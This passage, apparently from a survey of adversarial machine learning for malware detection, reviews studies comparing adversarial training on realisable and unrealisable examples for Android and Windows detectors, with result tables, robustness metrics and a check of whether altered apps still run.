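The small vulnerability detectors gained nothing from training on the wrong edit. Developers of Android malware detectors also have to choose what to train on. Altered feature vectors take a fraction of a second to make, but they may not match any working app. Realisable examples, which some working app could produce, take much longer to make.

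Theory does not settle whether it is worse to defend against feature vectors that no real program could have or to miss real attacks. In the MalConv experiments, training on the Greedy files protected the network even though the files did not run, which favours the easier option of training on examples that are not working programs. Earlier evidence from other detectors mostly favoured training on real programs.

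### Early evidence for realisable examples

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared training on realistic and unrealistic attacks for three tasks: classifying text, detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) from their traffic, and detecting Windows malware. For each task, they trained models on the same number of examples from each kind of attack, then tested all the models with a realistic attack.

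The difference in running time was largest for malware. PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which edits actual Windows programs, took 45.3. Generating 10,000 examples would take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with AIMED. The gap was small for text, where replacing words with synonyms took 0.7 seconds per example and the unrealistic attack took 0.15.

Training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet detector effectively, but it helped the text classifiers only partly and gave the malware detector little or no protection against AIMED. Generating more unrealistic examples did not change this.

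Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results with two measurements. One is the cosine similarity between the changes that two attacks make to the same input, which is 1 if both push it in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The other, which they call aggressiveness, measures how far an attack moves an input x to reach the altered version x̂:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

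D is the distance between two inputs, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. If the nearest such harmless program is 10 units away from a piece of malware and the attack moves the malware by 5, the aggressiveness is 0.5. On the malware task, PGD moved programs much less far than AIMED did, and in different directions. On the botnet task, the realistic and unrealistic attacks were similar in both direction and distance.

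If this explanation is right, a training example does not have to be a working program, as long as it changes the input in roughly the way a real attack would. That would fit GreedyBlock's results, since its changes resembled those of the real attacks. The botnet task was probably an easy case because its "realistic" attack, FENCE, also changes features rather than actual traffic, though it follows rules that keep the features consistent with each other.

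On Android, the gap looked even wider. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) retrained three detectors. The first, Drebin, checks an app for a long list of components and commands. The second is a neural network that uses the same features. The third, MaMaDroid, uses the probabilities of moving from one package or package family to another within the app's code. In each round, the researchers attacked the current detector, added the altered feature vectors to the training data and retrained it.

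One study retrained Android malware detectors on attacks that altered feature vectors and, separately, on attacks that edited actual apps. When tested against edited apps, the detectors retrained on altered vectors did as much as 96% worse than those retrained on edited apps, and some gained no protection. Retraining on one kind of edited app could also help against other kinds.

This is strong evidence, but only for the type of attack Berger and colleagues used, which rewrites an app's code to hide features the detector relies on, such as suspicious calls and text. Al-Dujaili and colleagues allowed features only to be added, so their training would never include such an example. Berger and colleagues left out attacks that pad an app with inactive code, and attackers who know the whole model.

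Pierazzi and colleagues' attack assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. The attacker uses that knowledge to choose pieces of code from harmless apps, then transplants them into malware. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce, and the apps evaded both the original Drebin classifier and a hardened version of it.

The expanded journal version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, adds an adversarial training experiment that uses about 150,000 apps and tests several kinds of model under different scenarios. A later study, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, reports that training on unrealisable examples in this experiment gave less robustness against realistic attacks than training on realisable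 ones, and lowered performance on ordinary apps. Cortellazzi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that criminals could realistically offer evasive malware as a service.

### More than 1,000 detectors

Four of the six people who wrote the journal version also worked on the later study, which disputes part of its conclusion. Bostani and colleagues suspected that the value of realisable examples depends on the detector, and most earlier work had hardened only one type of classifier. For the November 2025 version of their paper, they built a framework called Rubik that varies one setting at a time, and trained more than 1,000 detectors with it. The main settings were these:

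- The apps came from two collections. DREBIN20 has 151,473 apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph has 322,594 from 2012 to 2018. About 10% of each are malicious.
- The detectors read one of two feature sets. The DREBIN set (the name also belongs to the older collection that Grosse and colleagues used) has about 1.5 million features, of which Bostani and colleagues kept the 10,000 most distinctive. It is sparse, meaning that any one app has only a few of the features. The RAMDA set is much denser and has only 379.
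- There were three kinds of classifier: a deep neural network, a shallow decision tree, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weights like the five-feature detector in the hand-worked training step.
- The training examples came from PGD, from JSMA (which adds one influential feature at a time), or from one of two realistic attacks.

The realistic attacks also served as the tests. PK-Greedy is Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack. "PK" stands for perfect knowledge, and "greedy" means that the attack picks the edit that looks best at each step. EvadeDroid is a black-box attack that works by trial and error. Bostani and colleagues ran both on 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught before the attack. The budget limits the number of changed features and was the same in training and testing.

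The realisable training examples, however, were modified feature vectors rather than actual apps. Building an actual app takes over 200 seconds, so Bostani and colleagues worked out in advance which features each possible edit changes, and applied those changes directly to the feature vectors. This cut the time to about one second. The robustness tests seem to have used the same shortcut, since testing a detector took only 780 seconds.

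The experiment therefore compares feature vectors from PGD and JSMA, which can contain any combination of changes within the budget, with those from PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, which contain only combinations that the available edits would produce. This is a fair way to test whether realism matters in training, but it assumes that an edit has a predictable effect on any app's features and that the edited app would still work. Some researchers doubt the second assumption for transplanted code.

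### Opposite results on two feature sets

The next table gives the results for neural networks on DREBIN20. Each number is the gain in robust accuracy, in percentage points, over the same kind of network without adversarial training.

| Features | Budget | Trained on | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 50 | PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| DREBIN | 50 | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
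| DREBIN | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| DREBIN | 80 | PGD | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| DREBIN | 80 | JSMA | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| DREBIN | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| RAMDA | 90 | PGD | 45.7 | 57.6 |
| RAMDA | 90 | JSMA | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| RAMDA | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| RAMDA | 50 | PGD | 47.4 | 59.4 |
| RAMDA | 50 | JSMA | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| RAMDA | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |

On DREBIN features, training on realisable examples gave the network very little protection against attacks other than the one that produced them. Training on PK-Greedy examples worked well against PK-Greedy but had no noticeable effect against EvadeDroid. Training on EvadeDroid examples did not work well even against EvadeDroid. Training on unrealistic JSMA examples gave substantial protection against both attacks, and came within five points of PK-Greedy training against PK-Greedy.

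On RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid gave the best result of the whole experiment, and the protection carried over almost completely to PK-Greedy. The protection from training on PK-Greedy carried over only partly to EvadeDroid.

The number of features may explain this difference. Two attacks can add quite different features to the same app when there are 10,000 to choose from, but with only 379 they have to use many of the same ones, so learning to resist one attack gives a network much of what it needs to resist another. JSMA can add whichever features influence the network most, which may be why training on its examples protects against a wider range of attacks.

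Bostani and colleagues checked part of this on the RAMDA networks by counting how often each attack changed each feature during training and during testing. Some of the features that EvadeDroid changed most in training were among those that both attacks changed most in testing. JSMA's changes also overlapped with the attacks' changes. This agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding about direction. A training example seems useful if it changes the features that the attacker will change, whether or not the example is realisable.

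The comparison can't show that density itself is the cause, because the two feature sets also record different things about an app, and a budget of 50 features is 13% of the RAMDA list but only 0.5% of the DREBIN list. The most robust network is also a weaker detector when nobody is attacking it, since the network without adversarial training had an F1 of 82.8 on ordinary apps with RAMDA's features, compared with 88.9 with DREBIN's.

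### Linear detectors and decision trees

Training on realisable examples helped the simpler classifiers much less. On DREBIN features, it improved the SVM by 0.5 to 9.7 points and the decision tree by 0.9 to 6.2, while PGD training improved the SVM by 46 to 53 points.

On RAMDA features, training on realisable examples raised the SVM's robust accuracy by 20 to 35 points, while training on PGD examples raised it by 65 to 77. The decision tree was the only simple classifier for which realisable examples were competitive with PGD. Training it on EvadeDroid examples raised its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 62.2 points, compared with 62.1 for PGD.

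The two feature sets and three classifiers give 24 comparisons of one realistic training attack with the unrealistic attacks PGD and JSMA. The realistic examples gave the largest gain in five comparisons, four of them with neural networks, and tied in one. PGD, JSMA or both did better in the other 18. The better choice between PGD and JSMA depended on the classifier, so a defender couldn't have used the same one every time. On DREBIN features, JSMA training worked well for the neural network but was almost useless for the SVM.

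This contradicts the view that training examples must be realisable to stop realistic attacks. It does not directly contradict Berger and colleagues, because PK-Greedy mainly adds code, while their attacks rewrote code and hid features.

### Gains, robust accuracy and relative robustness

Bostani and colleagues call the figures in the table robust accuracy in their discussion, but in their chart's caption they call them robust accuracy gained from adversarial training. The caption appears to be right. For the RAMDA network trained on PGD with a budget of 50, they separately report a robust accuracy of 55.7% against PK-Greedy, while the chart shows 47.4. The difference of 8.3 would be the robust accuracy of the undefended network.

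The extreme values are gains over the undefended network, not detection rates. The DREBIN network trained on PK-Greedy caught 0.3 percentage points more of the malware altered by EvadeDroid than the undefended network did. The RAMDA network trained on EvadeDroid gained 86.0 points over a baseline of 8.3%, so it caught about 94% of the malware altered by PK-Greedy.

Gains are hard to compare between detectors that start from different levels. A detector with a robust accuracy of 60% cannot gain more than 40 points, however good the training. Bostani and colleagues therefore define the relative robustness from adversarial training as the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

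$$R_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

Here R_h is the robust accuracy of the hardened detector and R_v that of the ordinary ("vanilla") one, both in percent and under the same attack. For the PGD-trained RAMDA network, R_h = 55.7 and R_v = 8.3, so

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{55.7-8.3}{100-8.3}\times 100=\frac{47.4}{91.7}\times 100=51.7$$

Training thus removed about half of the undefended network's errors under attack. For the network trained on EvadeDroid, the same calculation gives 93.8%.

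Relative robustness is useful for judging a training method but not for choosing a detector. Suppose training raises one detector's robust accuracy from 10% to 55% and another's from 60% to 80%. Both have a relative robustness of 50%, but the first still misses 45% of the attacked malware and the second only 20%. Someone choosing between them would want the robust accuracy, which Bostani and colleagues give for only a few detectors.

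### The effect on ordinary apps

The next table shows F1 on unaltered DREBIN20 apps. Most entries are ranges because Bostani and colleagues trained each type of detector with two budgets, one for each realistic attack.

| Classifier and features | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | Realisable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9 | 88.9–89.7 | 88.8–89.0 | 89.1–90.4 |
| SVM, DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6–76.2 | 82.5 | 85.1–85.5 |
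| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4 | 78.9–79.4 | 80.8–82.0 | 82.1–83.6 |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5–81.7 | 81.3–81.5 | 82.3–82.6 |
| SVM, RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.0–51.8 | 53.1–54.6 | 70.9–71.2 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8–70.7 | 72.3–75.4 | 77.5–78.6 |

Training on realisable examples never lowered F1 by more than two points, which supports the earlier claim that it preserves performance on ordinary apps. The related claim that training on unrealisable examples damages this performance holds for the SVM and mostly for the decision tree, but hardly at all for the neural network, which lost at most 1.5 points.

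Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible examples make the two classes overlap artificially and shift the classifier's training toward regions where no real app can lie. A neural network is flexible enough to treat those regions separately. An SVM has only one weight per feature, so it can resist an attack that adds harmless-looking features only by giving those features less weight everywhere. This is also why the five-feature detector raised a false alarm after a single training step.

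The SVMs' large gains are therefore less attractive than they look. On RAMDA features, PGD training with a budget of 25 raised the SVM's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 74.9 points, but F1 fell from 71.3 to 51.8. F1 alone does not determine the false positive rate, but if the SVM caught 90% of unaltered malware both before and after training, that rate would have risen from about 7% to about 18%.

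Two detectors with the same F1 can perform very differently at a threshold as strict as MalConv's, so the neural networks' stable F1 doesn't show how much of their robustness would remain at a false positive rate that users would accept.

### Stronger examples and more of them

Weak training examples seem to be less of a problem for Android features than for images. Bostani and colleagues measured the loss on malware altered by two unrealistic attacks, PGD and JSMA, and found that PGD's versions fooled an undefended network with much higher confidence. This difference grew with the budget. Yet training on JSMA gave more robustness against the realistic attacks than training on PGD in half of the 240 comparisons on DREBIN20.

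Larger budgets did not reliably help either. Bostani and colleagues tried PGD training budgets of up to 800 features on the DREBIN set, in case a maximum of 100 was too small for a list of 10,000. Most detectors did about the same as before or slightly worse.

When Bostani and colleagues raised the share of malware altered during training from 10% towards 100%, neural networks often became more robust with little loss on ordinary apps. SVMs also became more robust, but their F1 fell further as the share rose. For neural networks, then, it is an advantage to use examples that are easy to generate in large numbers. Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, found that additional unrealistic examples did not help on Windows malware. The direction of the changes may again explain the difference, because adding more examples does not help if the changes in them are irrelevant.

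### Why full knowledge did not always make the stronger attacker

An attacker with full knowledge of an image classifier can make any change that a less informed attacker can, so with a good enough search the first should never do worse. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, however, can make different changes to an app. Suppose a detector's only remaining weakness is a feature that makes apps look harmless, and only EvadeDroid has an edit that adds it. PK-Greedy has access to the feature's exact weight but can't add the feature, while EvadeDroid may find the edit by trial and error.

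A greedy search may also miss a combination of edits that would have worked. Similarly, Bostani and colleagues think that in training on RAMDA features, EvadeDroid's blind exploration covered more of the possible attacks than an attack that follows the gradient towards only a few weak regions.

The evidence cited is that neural networks trained on PGD examples with DREBIN features had, in most cases, lower relative robustness against EvadeDroid than against PK-Greedy. This is not quite enough to show that EvadeDroid was the stronger attack. Suppose an undefended network caught 5% of malware altered by PK-Greedy and 40% of malware altered by EvadeDroid. If adversarial training let it catch 50% and 40% of the malware it had missed, its detection rates would rise to 52.5% and 64%. EvadeDroid would then be the weaker attack, even though relative robustness against it was lower.

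The network trained on PK-Greedy gives clearer evidence. Training raised its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 63.6 points, so that accuracy must be at least 63.6%. Against EvadeDroid, JSMA training added 48.4 points to the undefended network's accuracy, so the undefended network cannot have caught more than 51.6% of attacks. PK-Greedy training added only 0.3 points, which puts this network's accuracy against EvadeDroid at about 52% at most. The attacker who knew less was therefore more successful against this network. This is unsurprising because the network had trained on PK-Greedy, but a test with PK-Greedy alone would not have shown it.

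Bostani and colleagues recommend testing with both kinds of attacker. They also warn that an attack that keeps the malware working can still be unrealistic. For instance, Grosse and colleagues' attack added entries to an app's manifest, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender could remove these entries before classification by looking for permissions the app never uses.

### One training run per setting

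With 1,000 test apps, the random choice of apps can shift a result by about three percentage points either way. Randomness in training could matter much more. Bostani and colleagues noticed that the same model with the same budget could get a different F1 from one run to the next. Repeating more than 1,000 training runs would have taken too long, so they fixed the random seeds instead. This lets other researchers reproduce a result, but it doesn't show whether a different seed would have changed it.

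This is a serious problem for the decision trees. With PGD training on RAMDA features, the tree's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy was 58.1% with a budget of 50, 18.8% with 55, and 49.2% with 60. There is no obvious reason for a budget of 55 to give a much worse result than 50 or 60, so chance may well explain much of the 39-point drop. Bostani and colleagues looked for a cause in the roughness of the decision boundary, measured by how often small random changes to an app alter the prediction, but the roughness hardly changed.

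The neural network and the SVM were far steadier, with robust accuracy varying by only about three points over the same three budgets. The main differences for neural networks, such as 0.3 against 48.4 on EvadeDroid, are probably too large to be due to chance in a single run, but rerunning just these networks a few times would have settled this with little computation.

The study also limited training on realisable examples to DREBIN20. On APIGraph, detectors trained on examples generated by PGD or JSMA were often more accurate and more robust. Bostani and colleagues attributed this to a clearer separation between malicious and harmless apps. The labels may have contributed, because APIGraph counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, compared with four for DREBIN20. The higher threshold presumably left fewer borderline cases.

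### What realism costs

PGD and JSMA took 0.002 to 0.09 seconds per example, depending on the budget. A realisable example took about one second, even with the shortcut that avoids building apps, and a single pass through the data could take around 15 hours when training a neural network on PK-Greedy. Bostani and colleagues needed 4 to 140 hours per detector on a server with one high-end graphics processor, and more than six months for the whole study. Testing every combination of their settings would have required 26,880 detectors.

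They recommend realisable examples for deep networks that read a dense feature set, and unrealisable ones only for non-linear classifiers with sparse features. They advise against training linear models on unrealisable examples because doing so harms ordinary performance. Their results for neural networks support this advice, except that PK-Greedy was a poor choice even on RAMDA features if the attacker might use a different attack. Training on JSMA examples gave twice the protection against EvadeDroid, and those examples took less than a tenth of the time to make.

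## Android malware detectors: a learned attacker, new attack tools and the passage of time

Bostani and colleagues found that a neural network trained on one realistic attack could gain almost no robustness against another. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tried to get broader protection by generating the training examples with reinforcement learning. They also tested how hardened detectors perform when attackers gain new ways to edit apps, and when the detectors must be updated because apps have changed.

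### An attacker that learns from earlier attempts

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward that depends on the results. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action to maximize the total reward.

Here the actions are edits to a piece of malware, and the reward comes from getting the malware past a detector. Each edit adds code from a harmless app, and the attacker chooses from a fixed set of edits (3,143 for detectors that use DREBIN features). The attacker can apply the policy it learns to malware it has never seen, whereas older attacks start a new search for each sample. The main older attack in the study is PK-Greedy, which Bostani and colleagues also used.

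*Robust Android Malware Detection System against Adversarial Attacks using Q-Learning* (2021) describes a learned attack that fooled eight detectors 44% of the time on average with at most five changes, and a defence that cut that rate by about two-thirds.

With access only to a detector's verdicts, and at most 20 of them per app, McFadden and colleagues' attacker succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for PK-Greedy. These averages include many cases in which the attacker was trained against a different type of detector, with different features or older apps.

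All these attacks, and the training and tests below, took place in feature space. McFadden and colleagues changed the feature vectors directly, which is essentially the same shortcut Bostani and colleagues took. They ruled out combinations of edits that would conflict within an app, but we still don't know whether the altered apps would run.

### Fifteen rounds of hardening

The hardening experiments covered seven detectors that use DREBIN features. The two linear ones are an ordinary SVM and SecSVM, which limits the size of each weight. Three others are a random forest, Grosse and colleagues' neural network (DeepDrebin) and the RAMDA network. The last two were designed to cope with drift. They are HCC, from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), and the detector from *DRMD* (2025), which itself uses reinforcement learning.

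McFadden and colleagues used Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained on apps from 2021 or 2022 and attacked malware from the two years after that. Each round of hardening had three steps:

1. Train a new attack policy with full access to the current detector.
2. Collect every different adversarial example that the attacker produces while it learns.
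3. Add these examples to the detector's training data and retrain it.

The 15-round procedure extends one used on part of a commercial antivirus product in *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024). For comparison, McFadden and colleagues also hardened the same detectors with PK-Greedy.

The next table shows each attack's success rate afterwards, in percent. The last column gives F1 on unaltered apps in the first month of testing, after ordinary training, training on the learned attack and training on PK-Greedy.

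| Detector | Trained on learned attack: learned attack | Trained on learned attack: PK-Greedy | Trained on PK-Greedy: learned attack | Trained on PK-Greedy: PK-Greedy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.7 / 73.7 / 80.7 |
| SecSVM | 8.9 | 9.3 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 78.7 / 60.8 / 68.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 7.8 | 83.3 / 81.8 / 84.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 79.4 / 80.1 / 81.3 |
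| RAMDA | 16.0 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 | 80.9 / 79.6 / 77.5 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 46.6 | 82.3 / 81.7 / 77.6 |
| DRMD | 7.6 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 12.2 | 76.8 / 65.9 / 71.3 |
| Average | 9.9 | 16.3 | 62.4 | 35.6 | 80.4 / 74.8 / 77.3 |

On average, training on the learned attack protected detectors much better than training on PK-Greedy did, even against PK-Greedy itself. But the advantage against PK-Greedy came entirely from the two linear detectors. Against the other five, PK-Greedy succeeded 19% of the time after training on the learned attack and 20% after training on PK-Greedy.

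The advantage against the learned attack is more general. Without the linear detectors, the averages are 10% and 58%. Most of that gap comes from the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD, since DeepDrebin and HCC resisted the learned attack fairly well after either kind of training. HCC remained weak against PK-Greedy, which got past it about half the time.

Adversarial training also reduced clean performance unevenly. When trained on the learned attack, SecSVM lost 17.9 points of F1, DRMD lost 10.9 and the SVM lost 8.0, while none of the other four detectors lost more than 1.5. Linear detectors had also lost the most clean performance in Bostani and colleagues' experiments.

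### Variety or quantity?

McFadden and colleagues attribute the better protection to the variety of the training examples. PK-Greedy is deterministic and reuses a small group of edits. A policy that is still learning chooses edits partly at random, so it produces many different versions of the same malware.

For example, suppose that any two of five edits, A to E, would get a malicious app past the detector. PK-Greedy adds the two with the largest effect, say A and B, and the detector trains only on that pair. It may learn to detect the malware with A and B but still miss it with C and D. The learning attacker might try all ten pairs during training, which would leave fewer that still evade the detector.

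This explanation fits Al-Dujaili and colleagues' results, in which random rounding produced the most distinct training vectors and the best protection. *Phantomware* (2026) gives a similar reason for disappointing results with altered executables. One attack produced 49 new samples of a single malware family, but they were too alike to improve detection as much as a more varied set did.

However, the hardening experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. In a smaller trial, the learned attacker supplied about 52,000 different examples over the 15 rounds, but McFadden and colleagues give no matching count for PK-Greedy. Training on equal numbers of examples from both attacks would have tested their explanation better.

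The same trial shows that a detector can easily look safe when the attacker trains only briefly. The attacker found 16,209 new examples in the first round but 541 in the tenth. McFadden and colleagues then doubled its training time, as they did every five rounds, and it found 3,444 in the eleventh. In a parallel run without these increases, it found 88 in that round. The 9.9% in the table might therefore also rise if the attacker trained for longer.

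### When the attacker gets new edits

Both attacks in the table used the same edits that the defender had used for training, so they tested the detectors against a new search method but not against new edits.

To test this, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again with only half of the edits. They first attacked with that half, then added a tenth of the full set at a time until the attacker could use all of the edits.

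With the original half of the set, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on that attack and 49.5% of the time against detectors trained on PK-Greedy. With the full set, those rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%. PK-Greedy's success rates started at 14.6% and 26.6%, and the difference between the two kinds of training largely disappeared as its set grew.

Most of the protection therefore depended on knowing the attacker's edits. Presumably the detectors had learned to discount the features those edits add, but still treated other features as signs of a harmless app. Varied examples cover more combinations of known edits, but they can't include a feature that none of those edits adds.

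Doubling the set is a large change, and a defender would probably notice some of the new edits before an attacker had collected that many. But attackers could take code from any harmless app, so they have no obvious reason to stay within the defender's list. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders must keep hardening detectors as new edits appear, much as they must update them to follow temporal drift.

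### Updating without losing robustness

Temporal drift is severe in this collection. On average across the seven detectors and three feature sets, ordinary detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 35.6% of other malware from the same year, 63.8% from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. Very little of the 2024 malware therefore needed an adversarial edit to evade detection. The attack success rates count only malware that the detectors still caught, so they greatly understate the total share of malware that detectors miss.

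The labels contribute to these misses. Hypercube counts an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flag it, a threshold that includes many doubtful cases. With a threshold of four engines, the detectors missed 46.9% of malware from 2022 and 66.2% from 2023.

The usual remedy is active learning. Each month the detector selects new apps it is unsure about, analysts label them, and the detector trains on the labelled apps. Analysts can label only a small share of new apps. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play, and that an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand.

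McFadden and colleagues compared five setups over three years, allowing 400 labels a month. Their combined method, robust active learning, adds one round of hardening to each monthly update. It trains the learned attacker on that month's malware and includes the resulting adversarial examples in the update. The table shows average F1 on unaltered apps and average attack success rates, in percent.

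| Detector | F1 | Attacker with full knowledge | Attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary, updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardened, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the detectors' F1 but hardly hindered the attacks. When McFadden and colleagues applied the same updates to hardened detectors, the detectors regained accuracy but lost some of their robustness. The new apps used in the updates included no adversarial examples, so the detectors were free to rely on harmless-looking features again. Robust active learning kept almost all of the gains in both accuracy and robustness.

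The attack figures probably make the detectors look too robust, because the attackers never adapted their original policies to the updated detectors. Against hardened detectors without updates, these fixed policies succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% in the main hardening test. The table is good evidence that ordinary updating wears down robustness and that new adversarial examples can prevent this. It doesn't show that robust active learning would withstand an attacker who learns a new policy every month or uses new edits.

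### A new attack every month

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) ran new attacks against each month's detector. They also used Hypercube and calculated the effects of added code in feature space. PK-Greedy, which had full knowledge of the current detector, succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every ordinary detector from earlier work except RAMDA, where its success rate was 64.4%. Monthly updates on unaltered apps again did little to stop it.

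They then included the altered malware in the detectors' updates, as would happen if attackers submitted it to a real app store. PK-Greedy's success rate fell from 100% to 26.0% against DRMD and to 55.4% against DeepDrebin. It fell only to 82.9% against HCC and did not improve against the linear SVM. Real attacks can thus become useful training examples once analysts label them, although the benefit depends heavily on the detector. Even with these updates, the attack lowered F1 from 43.6 to 32.3 for DRMD and from 37.5 to 17.4 for DeepDrebin.

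*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* warns that an attacker could design apps that the detector would select for its training data. Even if correctly labeled, these apps might gradually shift the classifier until it misses other malware.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested hardening a Windows malware detector with edits to actual programs. The detector converts each program into an image. Every month it trains on older malware plus 500 recent programs, learning internal features that are similar for both groups. They attacked each updated detector with MalGuise, which changes a program's control flow, and with PGD, which changes the image directly, so the altered image may not correspond to any program.

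Before hardening, MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time and PGD 100%. Training on MalGuise versions of only the recent malware reduced MalGuise's success rate to 5%, with at most a four-point drop in the detection rate on unaltered malware. When Li and colleagues replaced the older malware with altered versions too, MalGuise's success rate fell to 3%, but the detection rate dropped by 32 to 44 points and each update took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76.

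Training on PGD images worked well against PGD but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. A defender who had tested only with PGD would have badly misjudged the detector's resistance to real programs. Hardening on the newest malware looks much more practical, at least against a known attack that was fairly weak to begin with.

### Detectors that added code cannot fool

Herzog and colleagues also proposed MalSets, a detector that does not depend on knowing the attacker's edits. Its malware score can never fall when an attacker adds features, which is also true of the monotone detectors that Gimenez and colleagues studied.

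MalSets gives each feature a list of 200 values and keeps only the highest value in each position across the whole app. It then adds up these maxima with weights that are never negative. Added code can raise a maximum but not lower one, so it can't lower the score. For example, if a suspicious feature has the value 0.9 in some position and the attacker adds features with the values 0.2 and 0.4 there, the maximum stays at 0.9.

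This holds for both new and known edits, as long as they only add features. PK-Greedy and four other attacks never succeeded against MalSets, which used no adversarial training.

MalSets also handles new features better. Most Android detectors ignore anything outside the feature list chosen during training, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a general language model to convert the text of each feature into numbers, so it can use feature names that were absent from its training data.

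Like other monotone detectors, MalSets can't lower an app's score because of harmless features. If a harmless app contains every feature of some piece of malware, MalSets must score it at least as high as that malware. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses the usual list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it reads all features.

Without attacks, MalSets had an F1 of 38.4, compared with 48.1 for a version whose final weights could be negative. When PK-Greedy altered all malware and the altered apps were included in the detector's updates, MalSets stayed at 38.4, while the other version fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker kept editing until the detector was confidently wrong. Ruling out negative final weights therefore seems worthwhile only where a large share of malware carries such edits. It also gives no guarantee against attackers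 who remove or disguise suspicious features, as Berger and colleagues' attacks did.

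## Android apps: do the modified programs still work?

In most of the Android experiments so far, nobody ran the altered malware to check that it still worked. If an altered app doesn't work, the attack hasn't preserved semantics, which is one of the four conditions for a realistic attack. A detector that lets the app through has then missed nothing dangerous. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) built apps with several published attacks, ran them on a phone, and found that many didn't work.

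### Five levels of checking

An altered app can pass or fail at five levels, each stricter than the one before:

1. Repackaging: the tools can put the edited parts back together into an app file.
2. Installation: a phone, or software that imitates one, accepts the file.
3. Launch: the app starts without crashing.
4. Logs: while the app is in use, Android's log shows no fatal error and no sign that inserted code ran when it shouldn't have.
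5. Traces: the app calls the same Android functions as the original, for instance to open a network connection or read stored data.

An app can pass the first four levels and still have lost its malicious behaviour, which often runs in the background and leaves nothing on the screen or in the log.

Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks. Two studies only repackaged the modified apps, one also installed them, three went as far as launching them, and four checked their logs. None compared execution traces. One of the more careful studies, *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023), reports that 50 pairs of original and altered apps showed the same interface when run, and that log messages confirmed the inserted functions never ran. A 2022 survey, *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, had already reported that most attacks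 came with no test of functionality, and called for a standard test.

For the strictest level, Scano and colleagues used a phone with Android 11. One program worked systematically through each app's screens while another recorded calls to security-related functions. An altered app passed if it made every recorded call that the original had made. This test also has gaps, because it ran for only four minutes on each pair of apps and did not count any extra calls the altered app made.

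### How many apps still worked

The table shows how many apps passed. PK-Greedy is Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. ADE, an attack from 2020, adds or disguises single elements, and AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack from 2023, transplants components. DroidBreaker is Scano and colleagues' own attack.

| Attack | Repackaged and installed | Clean log | Same calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy, as published | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
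| PK-Greedy, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| PK-Greedy, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Scano and colleagues could not build any apps with ADE's code, so they used apps that ADE's developers had released. For the version of PK-Greedy that was repaired twice, they report 32 in their table but 38 in their text.

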